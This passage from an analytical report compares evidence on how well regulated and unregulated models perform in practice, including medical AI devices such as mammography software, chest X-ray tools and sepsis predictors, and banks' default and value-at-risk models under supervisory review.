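The software performed much less well in clinics. After seven US facilities adopted it between 1998 and 2002, their biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers they found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Supporters could reply that these radiologists were new to the software and that film mammograms were becoming obsolete.

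*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed both objections. The study covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities, and used cancer registries to find out which women received a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

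Clinics chose whether to buy the software, so those that did may have differed from the rest. Lehman and colleagues therefore also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, possibly because radiologists more easily overlook a visible cancer if the software has not marked it. But these radiologists read most of their mammograms with the software, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

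The early studies probably looked better because they used selected mammograms with many more cancers than a clinic would see, which raises the share of marks that are correct. Lehman and colleagues estimate that in a clinic the software would reveal at most one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists in a clinic therefore have far less reason to take each mark seriously than those in the early studies did.

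The software may have been more useful in countries where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of the older products, cites evidence that one radiologist with the software was as sensitive as two without it. Using it could save radiologists' time even if it did not find more cancers.

The ImageChecker was documented, tested and reviewed by the FDA before it reached the market, yet software of this kind brought no measurable benefit to routine US screening. A developer can therefore meet a demanding standard of evidence with a test that poorly predicts how well the software works in clinics. The review may still have been useful, since clinics might have bought something worse without it.

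### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

Performance can also fall when a model moves from one hospital to another. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, describe a demonstration they first published in 2021. They built three models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each trained on images from a different US hospital, and tested every model at all three. The same group repeated the exercise in Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, with these AUROC scores:

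| Where the model was trained | Tested at NIH Clinical Center | Tested at Stanford | Tested at Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 0.848 | 0.727 | 0.645 |
| Stanford | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.830 |
| Beth Israel | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.879 |

Every model did best at the hospital that supplied its training images, but how much worse it did elsewhere varied widely. The Stanford model's score fell by only about 0.02 at Beth Israel, while the NIH model's fell by 0.20. A developer who tests at one extra hospital could therefore be reassured or alarmed, depending on the hospital.

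A model can learn any pattern that separates sick from healthy patients in its training images, even one that has little to do with the disease. If a hospital takes most of its X-rays of collapsed lungs after a doctor has inserted a drainage tube, a model trained there could score well by detecting the tube, but miss untreated patients elsewhere. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, image formats, technicians' habits and patients.

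In 2021, Wu and colleagues attributed the falls in performance to differences in patient demographics. The demonstration can't confirm that, because the three hospitals differed in all these ways at once. But it showed that an average score can hide a growing gap between groups. At Beth Israel, the AUROC of the model trained there differed by 0.024 between white and Black patients. For the two models from other hospitals, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.109.

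The researchers tested their own models, not authorised products, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The results still help readers interpret FDA's public summaries, in which most manufacturers don't state how many hospitals they tested at. A hospital cannot tell from a single good score whether the model will work on its own patients.

### Updating a model after clearance

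Retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy. In the 2024 study, Wu and colleagues retrained each model on 5,000 images from a new hospital. The NIH model's AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 at Beth Israel but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the NIH. Across all six combinations, AUROC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by an average of 0.176 at the old one.

If a model works badly at one hospital, its manufacturer may need a separate version for that hospital, which is difficult when FDA clears one fixed product. Wu and colleagues note that, when they wrote, retraining a cleared model generally required a new submission and FDA's 510(k) rules did not allow retraining for individual sites.

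They then searched FDA records up to July 2023 to see how often manufacturers updated their products. Of 416 AI devices, 101 had at least one reported update, but manufacturers reported retraining only six with new data. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new task, such as detecting fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist.

Retraining may have been rare because new submissions are expensive, which would mean that the mandate was holding back better models. Other possible reasons are that retraining requires new data and expert labels, and that companies can advertise a new feature more easily than a small gain in accuracy. More than six models may have been retrained, since manufacturers of another 22 devices described changes to the model too vaguely to classify. Predetermined change control plans should now lower the regulatory cost.

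Few published studies appear to track the accuracy of an authorised product over several years, so nobody outside the companies can say how many of the devices that were never retrained have become less accurate.

### Competing products on the same X-rays

A fairer way to judge authorised products is to run several of them on the same patients, chosen by someone other than the manufacturers. Researchers in the Netherlands did this with products that read X-rays. Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR* reports tests of nine of the 17 eligible products on images from seven Dutch hospitals.

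Two of the nine products estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors assess growth. Their typical errors were 0.63 and 0.57 years, compared with 0.68 for human readers, differences small enough to be due to chance. The other seven look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers used CT scans to establish which patients had nodules. Human readers had an average AUROC of 0.81. Four products scored higher, from 0.86 to 0.93, and the other three did not clearly differ from the readers.

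These are good results, and they come from hospitals that had no product to sell. But eight eligible products went untested. If those were mostly weaker, the results make the market look better than it is.

A British comparison published in May 2026 found much larger differences. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield ran seven commercial products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients at one centre. Patients were included whatever their reason for coming, so the mix was close to what a hospital would see. Only 72 had a confirmed lung cancer visible on the X-ray.

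| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 1.5% | 28.4% |

The least sensitive product flagged 15 of the 72 cancers and the most sensitive flagged 56. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, even with so few cancers. Three products found more tumours than the radiologists had originally reported, and four found fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, with the excess ranging from 10 to 2,039.

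Sensitivity varied much more than AUROC, probably in part because each manufacturer chooses the score above which its product flags an X-ray. A higher threshold misses more cancers but causes fewer false alarms, which may suit a hospital that sends every flagged patient straight for a CT scan. A hospital that only uses the product to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first can tolerate more false alarms. Low sensitivity doesn't always mean a product is bad, but a hospital would need to know about it before buying.

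All seven products carried the CE mark, according to Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*. European conformity assessment evidently did not ensure that they were similarly accurate. Each manufacturer has to file evidence for the claims it makes about its product, but the process does not require rival manufacturers to use the same test. The FDA had cleared only one of the seven, which is too few to compare the European and US systems.

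The Sheffield test was limited to X-rays from one hospital and one type of machine. The researchers also tested the software alone, whereas in practice a radiologist would usually see the result and could overrule it. An earlier Danish comparison of commercial chest X-ray tools was less favourable to AI. Its lead researcher told Imaging Technology News that radiologists generally did better than the software on a realistic variety of patients.

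The Dutch and British comparisons both show that some authorised products can match or beat human readers at a specific task. They also suggest a cheap way to help buyers choose between products. If regulators or hospitals kept a private set of images and ran every new product on it, buyers would get comparable figures that manufacturers could not improve by choosing easier cases. The set would need images from many hospitals, and its owner would have to keep replacing them as scanners and patients changed.

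### Clinical trials and who asked for them

The strongest favourable evidence also comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, much as the older products did.

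*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. It focuses on interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do.

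ecancer describes the trial as showing that AI reduced later cancer diagnoses by 12%. That goes too far. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI could have cut interval cancers by a third or raised them by nearly a fifth. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time.

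The Swedish results from MASAI may not apply everywhere. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. Still, MASAI is much better evidence than the studies that first supported the ImageChecker, because it randomised women in a working screening programme and followed them to see which cancers screening had missed.

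The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the trial, so regulators can take little credit for it. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The FDA cleared that version in June 2021, two months after the trial had begun and years before its results. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2023) found that the public summary contained no information about how the company had tested the software. The product was nevertheless effective and well tested. A paper published in 2022 reported a test on 15,000 examinations, with an AUROC of 0.93 or more.

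FDA may deserve more credit for some other trials. Yuba and Iwasaki looked at eight products that find or diagnose disease and that manufacturers had since updated. Two of them, GI Genius and IDx-DR, had originally used the De Novo route. Both came with tests on new patients:

- *GI Genius* helps doctors find growths in the colon that can become cancer. In a randomised trial of 700 patients, doctors found at least one in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.
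- *IDx-DR* detects eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff without specialist training photographed the eyes of 819 patients at ten primary-care clinics, and the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%.

The other six products took the 510(k) route, and their manufacturers tested the first versions on stored images. The maker of GI Genius also used the 510(k) route when it adapted the product to another brand of endoscope, and it tested the new version on 40 stored videos.

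This pattern fits the idea that developers test their products more rigorously when a regulator has no older product to compare them with. But the pattern is based on only two products, and a company with a new kind of product also needs to persuade doctors that it works, so it might have run the same trial without the FDA. A trial before launch may also miss effects that take years to appear. Fraser (2026) warns in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* that doctors who rely on AI during colonoscopies may lose some of their skill at finding growths.

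### The Epic sepsis model as a comparison

The best-known failure of a medical model that FDA had not cleared involves a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest supplier of health-record software to US hospitals, built the model using more than 400,000 patient records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals then switched it on.

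Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

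Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

Timing was another problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites a study in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so many of its warnings came too late to help.

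An expert could have noticed both problems in a clear description of the model, which would state how Epic defined sepsis and which data the model used. This is the best reason to think that a documentation mandate with outside review would have helped. But nobody knows whether the FDA's reviewers would have objected, or whether Epic would have rebuilt the model if they had.

The failure also doesn't show that authorised models are better in general. The Epic model is not a typical unregulated product, because it drew attention from researchers and journalists for being widely used in hospitals and performing badly. Predicting an illness hours in advance is also harder than finding a visible tumour. And the mammography software failed to improve screening even though it had passed the FDA's strictest review.

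*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version still produced many alerts, most of them false. Public criticism from independent researchers may have pushed Epic to improve the model, but it may have been planning a new version anyway.

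Another sepsis model, TREWS, did much better without FDA clearance. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that in a study at five hospitals it had an AUROC of 0.88, and about 27% of its alerts were correct. Patients whose doctors confirmed an alert within three hours were less likely to die than those whose doctors took longer. The researchers did not randomise patients, so some of this difference may be because some patients were easier to diagnose. But anyone who treats the failure of one unregulated model as evidence for regulation should also treat TREWS's apparent success as evidence against it.

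FDA has since authorised a sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026) compares it with the scoring systems and blood tests that hospitals already use, but not with Epic's model. Doctors order the ImmunoScore for particular patients, and it needs 12 measurements, including two blood markers of inflammation. Epic's model runs automatically on hospital patients, most of whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, so comparing AUROCs from separate studies would be misleading. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to run both tools on the same patients when a doctor first considers sepsis, and count how many cases each one identifies before treatment begins.

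One small study compared a regulated language model product with an unregulated one. In 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first product based on a large language model to receive the CE mark as a medical device in risk class IIb. It answers doctors' questions by searching a curated collection of guidelines and medical papers. In the study, which Fraser cites, it was no better than a general-purpose language model at suggesting rare diagnoses in rheumatology. Rare diseases are a narrow test, and published guidelines may contain little about them, so the certified product could still be more reliable for the questions doctors ask most.

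## Bank models checked against defaults and trading losses

Bank models are easier to check than medical models because banks record their predictions in advance and the outcomes are known on a fixed schedule. To test a medical model, researchers usually have to gather patients' records and establish who was ill. A bank's probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower will default within a year, so anyone with the records can count the defaults a year later. Trading models forecast the next day's losses, so they can be checked even sooner.

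Low risk estimates also reduce the capital a bank needs. Capital comes from shareholders and retained profits, and it absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on depositors and other lenders. Banks generally prefer to borrow, partly because of how governments tax debt and protect depositors.

### How a default estimate sets capital

Banking rules require banks to hold capital equal to a share of their risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Suppose a bank lends a German company €100 without collateral. Under the standard approach, the loan normally has a risk weight of 100%, whatever the bank thinks of the borrower. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs €8 of capital.

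In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II took effect in Germany. It let banks replace the fixed weight with one calculated from their own PD estimates, if supervisors approved the model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, work through the effect for a loan with the median PD, 0.38%. The official formula gives this loan a risk weight of about 65%, so the bank needs €5.19 of capital. If the bank has underestimated the borrower's risk, it should hold more:

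| True PD | Error in the reported 0.38% | Correct risk weight | Capital needed per €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | None | 65% | €5.19 |
| 0.49% | 22% too low | 73% | €5.85 |
| 0.54% | 29% too low | 76% | €6.09 |

An estimate that is 22% too low therefore saves the bank €0.66 of capital on every €100 it lends, and one that is 29% too low saves €0.90. On €10 billion of such loans, the bank would hold €66 million to €90 million less than the regulator intended. Under the formula, required capital rises steeply at low PDs and then flattens, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on the safest borrowers.

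### German loans with and without capital at stake

To get a model approved in Germany, a bank divided its loans into portfolios and gave supervisors a timetable for moving each one to the new approach. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. It could not move individual loans in or out of a portfolio to save capital.

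The system was so expensive that only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied to use it. These were the largest banks, and they held about half of the loans. After the reform they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks, so the cost of compliance may have helped large banks gain business from small ones.

Supervisors could not examine every model at once, and they made banks wait if a model needed more data or performed poorly. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore determined its capital requirements only for the portfolios that supervisors had certified. The bank reported probabilities of default (PDs) to the German central bank for both these portfolios and those still awaiting certification.

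Behn and colleagues used this delay to compare estimates for the same company in the same year. A company might have borrowed from one bank whose estimate set its capital requirement and from another whose estimate did not. Both banks were predicting the same event, since a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as being in default on all of them. The estimates that set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

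The certified estimates were also too low compared with what happened. These are averages for loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012:

| | Certified portfolios | Waiting portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Annual loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Certified estimates were too low in all five years, including the recovery, while estimates for waiting portfolios were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Germany's recession during this period could make even a good model look too optimistic, but it doesn't easily explain this difference. The error in the certified portfolios shrank over time. In 2008 banks predicted that 1.5% of these loans would default, and 3.1% did. In 2010 they predicted 2.0%, and 2.3% did.

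To see how much capital was missing, Behn and colleagues sorted the certified loans into four equal groups by reported PD. They then recalculated the capital for each group from its actual default rate:

| Reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| Second quarter | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| Third quarter | €6.7 | €9.4 |
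| Highest quarter | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76% of the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of the increase would have come from the quarter of loans that banks had rated safest. Banks estimated the average probability of default in that group at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted.

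Some of the €34.7 billion may reflect random error. When researchers sort borrowers by an imperfect estimate of risk, the group with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk the model happened to understate. More of them will default than predicted, even if the model is right on average. If random error were the only cause, the group with the highest estimates should default less often than predicted, but it defaulted about 1.2 times as often as predicted. Random error therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, but the €34.7 billion does not measure what banks saved by deliberately lowering their estimates.

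The certified models had better discrimination than those awaiting certification but worse calibration. The approval process may explain the better discrimination, since supervisors held back weaker models, but that does not mean it improved any individual model. Because discrimination depends only on ranking, a reviewer who focuses on it could miss the low estimates that reduce capital.

### Why the certified estimates were too low

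The errors were largest where banks had the most to gain. Banks underestimated risk most for the safest borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks with less capital, and banks that depended more on income from lending, also reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same company in the same year.

Banks charged higher interest rates on loans in certified portfolios, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests they knew some of these loans were riskier than they had reported. However, Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of the nearly 297,000 loan records.

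The problem was concentrated in new lending. Among certified loans, those made in the year after the reform had a larger shortfall than those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Banks do not seem to have simply cut their estimates once a model was approved, since an existing loan's PD did not change significantly when the loan moved from a waiting to a certified portfolio. Behn and colleagues suggest that supervisors would have noticed sudden cuts to existing estimates, whereas a loan officer could more easily leave doubts about a new borrower's management out of the model.

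The winner's curse could also explain the low estimates without any intent to mislead the supervisor. If several banks assess a company's default risk, the most optimistic one is likely to offer the best terms and win the business, so the lender's estimate will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but a bank that truly thought a borrower was unusually safe would have little reason to charge it more.

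The German study nearly isolates the effect of tying capital to a bank's own estimates, but it does not isolate the effect of documentation, because the same banks ran both sets of models and had to satisfy supervisors about both. Without certification, the estimates might have been even lower. Banks may also have been especially cautious while waiting for approval, which would widen the gap between the two sets of estimates but would not explain why the certified ones were lower than actual defaults. The study shows that prior approval and annual validation were not enough to prevent biased estimates.

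Supervisors may have missed the bias because they assessed hundreds of models one at a time. Suppose a model gives each of 500 borrowers a PD of 1%, so that five defaults are expected. Even if the PDs are correct, there is about a 13% chance of eight or more defaults, so a supervisor who sees eight can't conclude much. If 20 such models together predict 100 defaults and 160 occur, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, unless a recession has caused many companies to fail together. Supervisors could have pooled the results this way without asking banks for more documentation.

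The data end in 2012, before the European Central Bank took over supervision of many of these banks and began its own review of their models, so the size of the bias may have changed since.

### Banks that disagree about the same borrower

American banks also gave very different estimates for the same companies. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. They took PDs from 15 large US and foreign banks for loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013, and compared each PD with the median for the same loan.

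One bank's estimates of the probability of default were on average 25% below the median, while another's were 69% above it. If the median estimate for a group of 1,000 borrowers were 1%, the first bank would expect about 8 defaults and the second about 17, so at least one bank's estimates must be badly calibrated.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. For each percentage point by which a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was lower, its PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average. The pattern also appeared when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained by some banks being consistently more optimistic and choosing to hold less capital. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimate.

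Estimates from banks with less capital were also less useful for explaining the interest rates those banks charged. This suggests that their loan officers knew things about borrowers that the reported PDs did not reflect.

Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with defaults, so the bank furthest from the median could in principle be the most accurate. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, although they could expect them to later. The data run from a year before US regulators issued SR 11-7 to more than two years after. Plosser and Santos analysed the whole period together, so their results don't show whether banks agreed more after the guidance was issued.

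### Trading models before, during and after the 2008 crisis

A bank's trading loss should exceed its value-at-risk on only about 1% of days. Supervisors call each such day an exception. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) checked daily records from five large US banks.

Before June 2007 the models were far too cautious. Most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and the average value-at-risk was about twice as high as it should have been. This was partly because banks counted fees and interest in their daily trading results, while the models covered only changes in the value of their holdings. The extra income could offset a trading loss and prevent an exception.

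During the crisis the same banks' models were not cautious enough. Three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on about 5% and 10%. A rate of 10% is about 25 exceptions a year. The exceptions also came in clusters, so a bank that had just suffered an unexpected loss was more likely to suffer another.

These two errors almost cancelled out over the whole period. For four of the five banks, the overall share of days with exceptions was not significantly different from 1%. A validator who looked only at the total could have approved a model that overstated risk for years and then understated it when the bank most needed an accurate estimate.

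The models failed partly because they adjusted slowly. Three of the banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to a bank's current holdings. On average, the five banks used about three years of market history, so in 2007 most of their data came from calm markets.

O'Brien and Szerszeń compared the banks' models with a much simpler one that used only each bank's past trading results and gave more weight to recent volatility. Before the crisis, the simpler model's average exception rate was 0.9%, almost exactly right. During the crisis, it still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster.

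At the three banks with fewer exceptions, the banks' models did predict which days would have large gains or losses better than the simple model, because they included the bank's current holdings. Like the certified German models, they were informative about relative risk but got the overall level wrong.

*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the banks became too cautious again after the crisis, while the simple models were mostly accurate. *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* (Tran and Tran) found a similar pattern at seven large international banks, which overstated their risk before and after the crisis and had mixed results during it.

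Banks overstated their trading risk for years, even though a higher value-at-risk increases the capital they need. This is hard to explain if banks always report the lowest figure they can. They may have accepted the higher capital requirement to avoid exceptions (days when losses exceed the value-at-risk), which attract supervisors' attention and can lead to a penalty.

### Under-reporting when capital is short

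The penalty for exceptions is meant to discourage banks from understating their trading risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) explain the basic rule in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*. A bank multiplies its one-day value-at-risk by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to get a ten-day figure, then multiplies that by at least three to get the capital it needs. If it has more than four exceptions in a year, supervisors raise the second multiplier, which reaches four at ten exceptions.

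Suppose a bank's true one-day value-at-risk is $100 million. If it reports this honestly, it needs 100 × 3.16 × 3, or about $949 million, of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs about $759 million and saves $190 million. If it later has ten exceptions, the multiplier rises to four and it needs $1,012 million, which is $63 million more than if it had reported honestly. A bank short of capital today might accept that risk, particularly if it expects to raise money more cheaply next year.

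Begley and colleagues tested this idea on 16 large banks from the United States, Canada and Europe. They counted the exceptions in each quarter, when an accurate model would average about 0.63:

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, a large increase given the study-wide average of 0.54. The researchers compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that affected all banks. Riskier trading alone should not produce this result, because an accurate model would report a higher value-at-risk and exceptions would stay just as rare.

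The main alternative explanation is that a crisis can damage a bank's capital and expose a bad model at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the penalty threshold. A fifth exception brings extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank that already has five has less reason to. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

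Begley and colleagues argue that a model's quality is unlikely to change sharply between four exceptions and five. This is reasonable, but exceptions cluster, so banks just above the threshold may also have been going through a worse period. The result is more convincing alongside the finding that banks' reported value-at-risk responded less to recent market volatility when they had less equity, as would happen if they used their freedom over modelling choices to keep the figure down.

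### Changes in US rules

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) found little sign that backtests helped banks find and replace bad models. The study used the model changes that 17 American, Canadian and European banks reported between 2002 and 2019. Banks that had recently had more exceptions were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. The compulsory backtests therefore seem to have done little by SR 11-7's own test, which is whether validation leads to changes in models, although banks may have made unannounced improvements.

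Sizova also examined a 2013 change in US capital rules meant to capture trading risk better. Afterwards, US banks had 50% more under-reporting and reported 35% less risk. Sizova concludes that banks were still hiding risk. But US banks' models seem to have been too cautious after the crisis, so the models could have become more accurate by estimating less risk. If US banks started from the average of 0.15 exceptions a quarter that Begley and colleagues found for 2010–2013, a 50% increase would bring them to about 0.23, still well below the expected 0.63.

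These bank studies come closest to a before-and-after test of an American rule with the 2013 change, which concerned capital, not documentation. None compares the accuracy of US models before and after SR 11-7 or tests machine-learning credit models separately. The German PD models relied mainly on companies' accounts.

In the data that Begley and colleagues collected, exceptions fell by about 90% between 2007–2009 and 2010–2013, the period in which SR 11-7 appeared. A simple before-and-after comparison could be very misleading, because markets had also calmed down and the sample included European and Canadian banks that did not have to follow the guidance at home.

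Smaller banks might provide a better test. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many of them, adopted the guidance only in 2017, and only for banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Researchers could compare these banks' default predictions with those of similar-sized banks that had been under SR 11-7 since 2011. This would require confidential data from regulators, but it could come closer to measuring the effect of the guidance itself, because banks of this size generally do not use their own models to set capital and so have much less reason to report low probabilities of default.

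## What inspections and investigations found inside banks

Bank supervisors can see confidential records that outside researchers can't. They can also question the people who built a model, check its calculations and order the bank to change it. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's biggest banks, launched a large review of this kind. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports the results of 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

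These banks had to document and validate the models they used to calculate their capital, and supervisors had already approved those models, so the review was a second, closer look.

### Faults in approved models

The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings, the ECB's term for deficiencies that need attention. The ECB grades each finding by its possible effect on the bank's finances, capital, governance or risk control, and it put about 30% in the two most severe of its four grades.

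Many findings concerned loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. Under the official formula, required capital rises in proportion to this figure, so a bank that raises its estimate from 20% to 25% needs a quarter more capital for the same loan.

| Models examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Retail and small-business loans: probability of default | 67% |
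| Retail and small-business loans: loss given default, where reviewed | 95% |
| Loans to larger companies and banks, and specialised lending: either estimate | 96% |
| Trading: value-at-risk method | About 60% |
| Losses if a trading partner defaults: validation | 63% (5 of 8) |

More than 70% of investigations into models for retail and small-business loans found no severe problem with how banks counted past defaults, but many of the models were poor at separating risky borrowers from safe ones. Banks did worse on loss given default, and every investigation that covered it found some fault in how the bank had calculated its losses on past defaults. Larger companies default so rarely that some banks struggled to find representative data, and a few estimated their losses without any.

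A severe finding can concern governance or a missing process, so these figures don't mean that 95% of the models were badly wrong. The selection of credit models also affects the figures. The ECB could review all the trading models, but there were too many credit models, so it picked those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. The average credit model may have been better than the ones it reviewed.

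The ECB also cautions that some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently in the past, or because banks had lacked clear guidance. A bank might therefore have followed its previous supervisor's instructions exactly and still received a finding. Some banks had also departed from rules that were still in draft.

Even with these allowances, the review is strong evidence that a model can be approved and fully documented and still break the rules. However, the ECB had no undocumented models for comparison.

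### When supervisors asked for changes and when they asked for explanations

After an investigation, the ECB could impose obligations, which are binding orders with deadlines. Some required the bank to change something, some required a change unless the bank could show that none was necessary, and the rest required only more analysis, a better justification or better documents.

Supervisors often asked for better documentation and justification when the rules left banks free to design their own approach, but were more likely to require a bank to change its model when the rules were specific.

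Two parts of a default model illustrate the difference. To calculate a one-year default rate, a bank divides the number of borrowers who defaulted during the year by the number in good standing at the start. If it leaves out some defaults, a supervisor can point to the rule and order a recount. The bank must also choose which years to use for a long-run average. A period of mostly good years would make lending look too safe, but no single rule can set the right years for every bank, so supervisors often asked the bank to explain why its period was representative.

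The pattern has exceptions. When banks lacked an adequate margin of conservatism (an amount added to an estimate to allow for errors and gaps in the data), supervisors mostly ordered them to make changes. Even a "change" order did not always alter the model's estimates. Adding a missing margin changed a bank's estimates directly, but some banks had no system for setting margins and had to create one, which might change their estimates later.

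Requests for justification can still improve a model. A bank that cannot defend its choice of years may decide to use different ones, and the "change or explain" orders explicitly allow either response. The ECB does not report the figure that would matter most here, which is how often banks changed the model and how often they only wrote a better explanation.

A regulator that wants better models rather than better explanations therefore has a reason to write specific rules where it can. But if every bank has to use the same flawed method, they will all make the same mistake. In some areas regulators have stopped relying on either approach. The final Basel III agreement no longer lets banks use their own estimates of loss given default for some kinds of borrower that rarely default.

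### Did higher capital mean better models?

Most banks had at least a year to carry out an order. If a model was understating the capital a bank needed, the ECB imposed a limitation in the meantime. A limitation restricts how the bank may use the model or changes the model's results until the bank has fixed the problem. Of the 253 decisions that followed the review, 74% contained at least one limitation.

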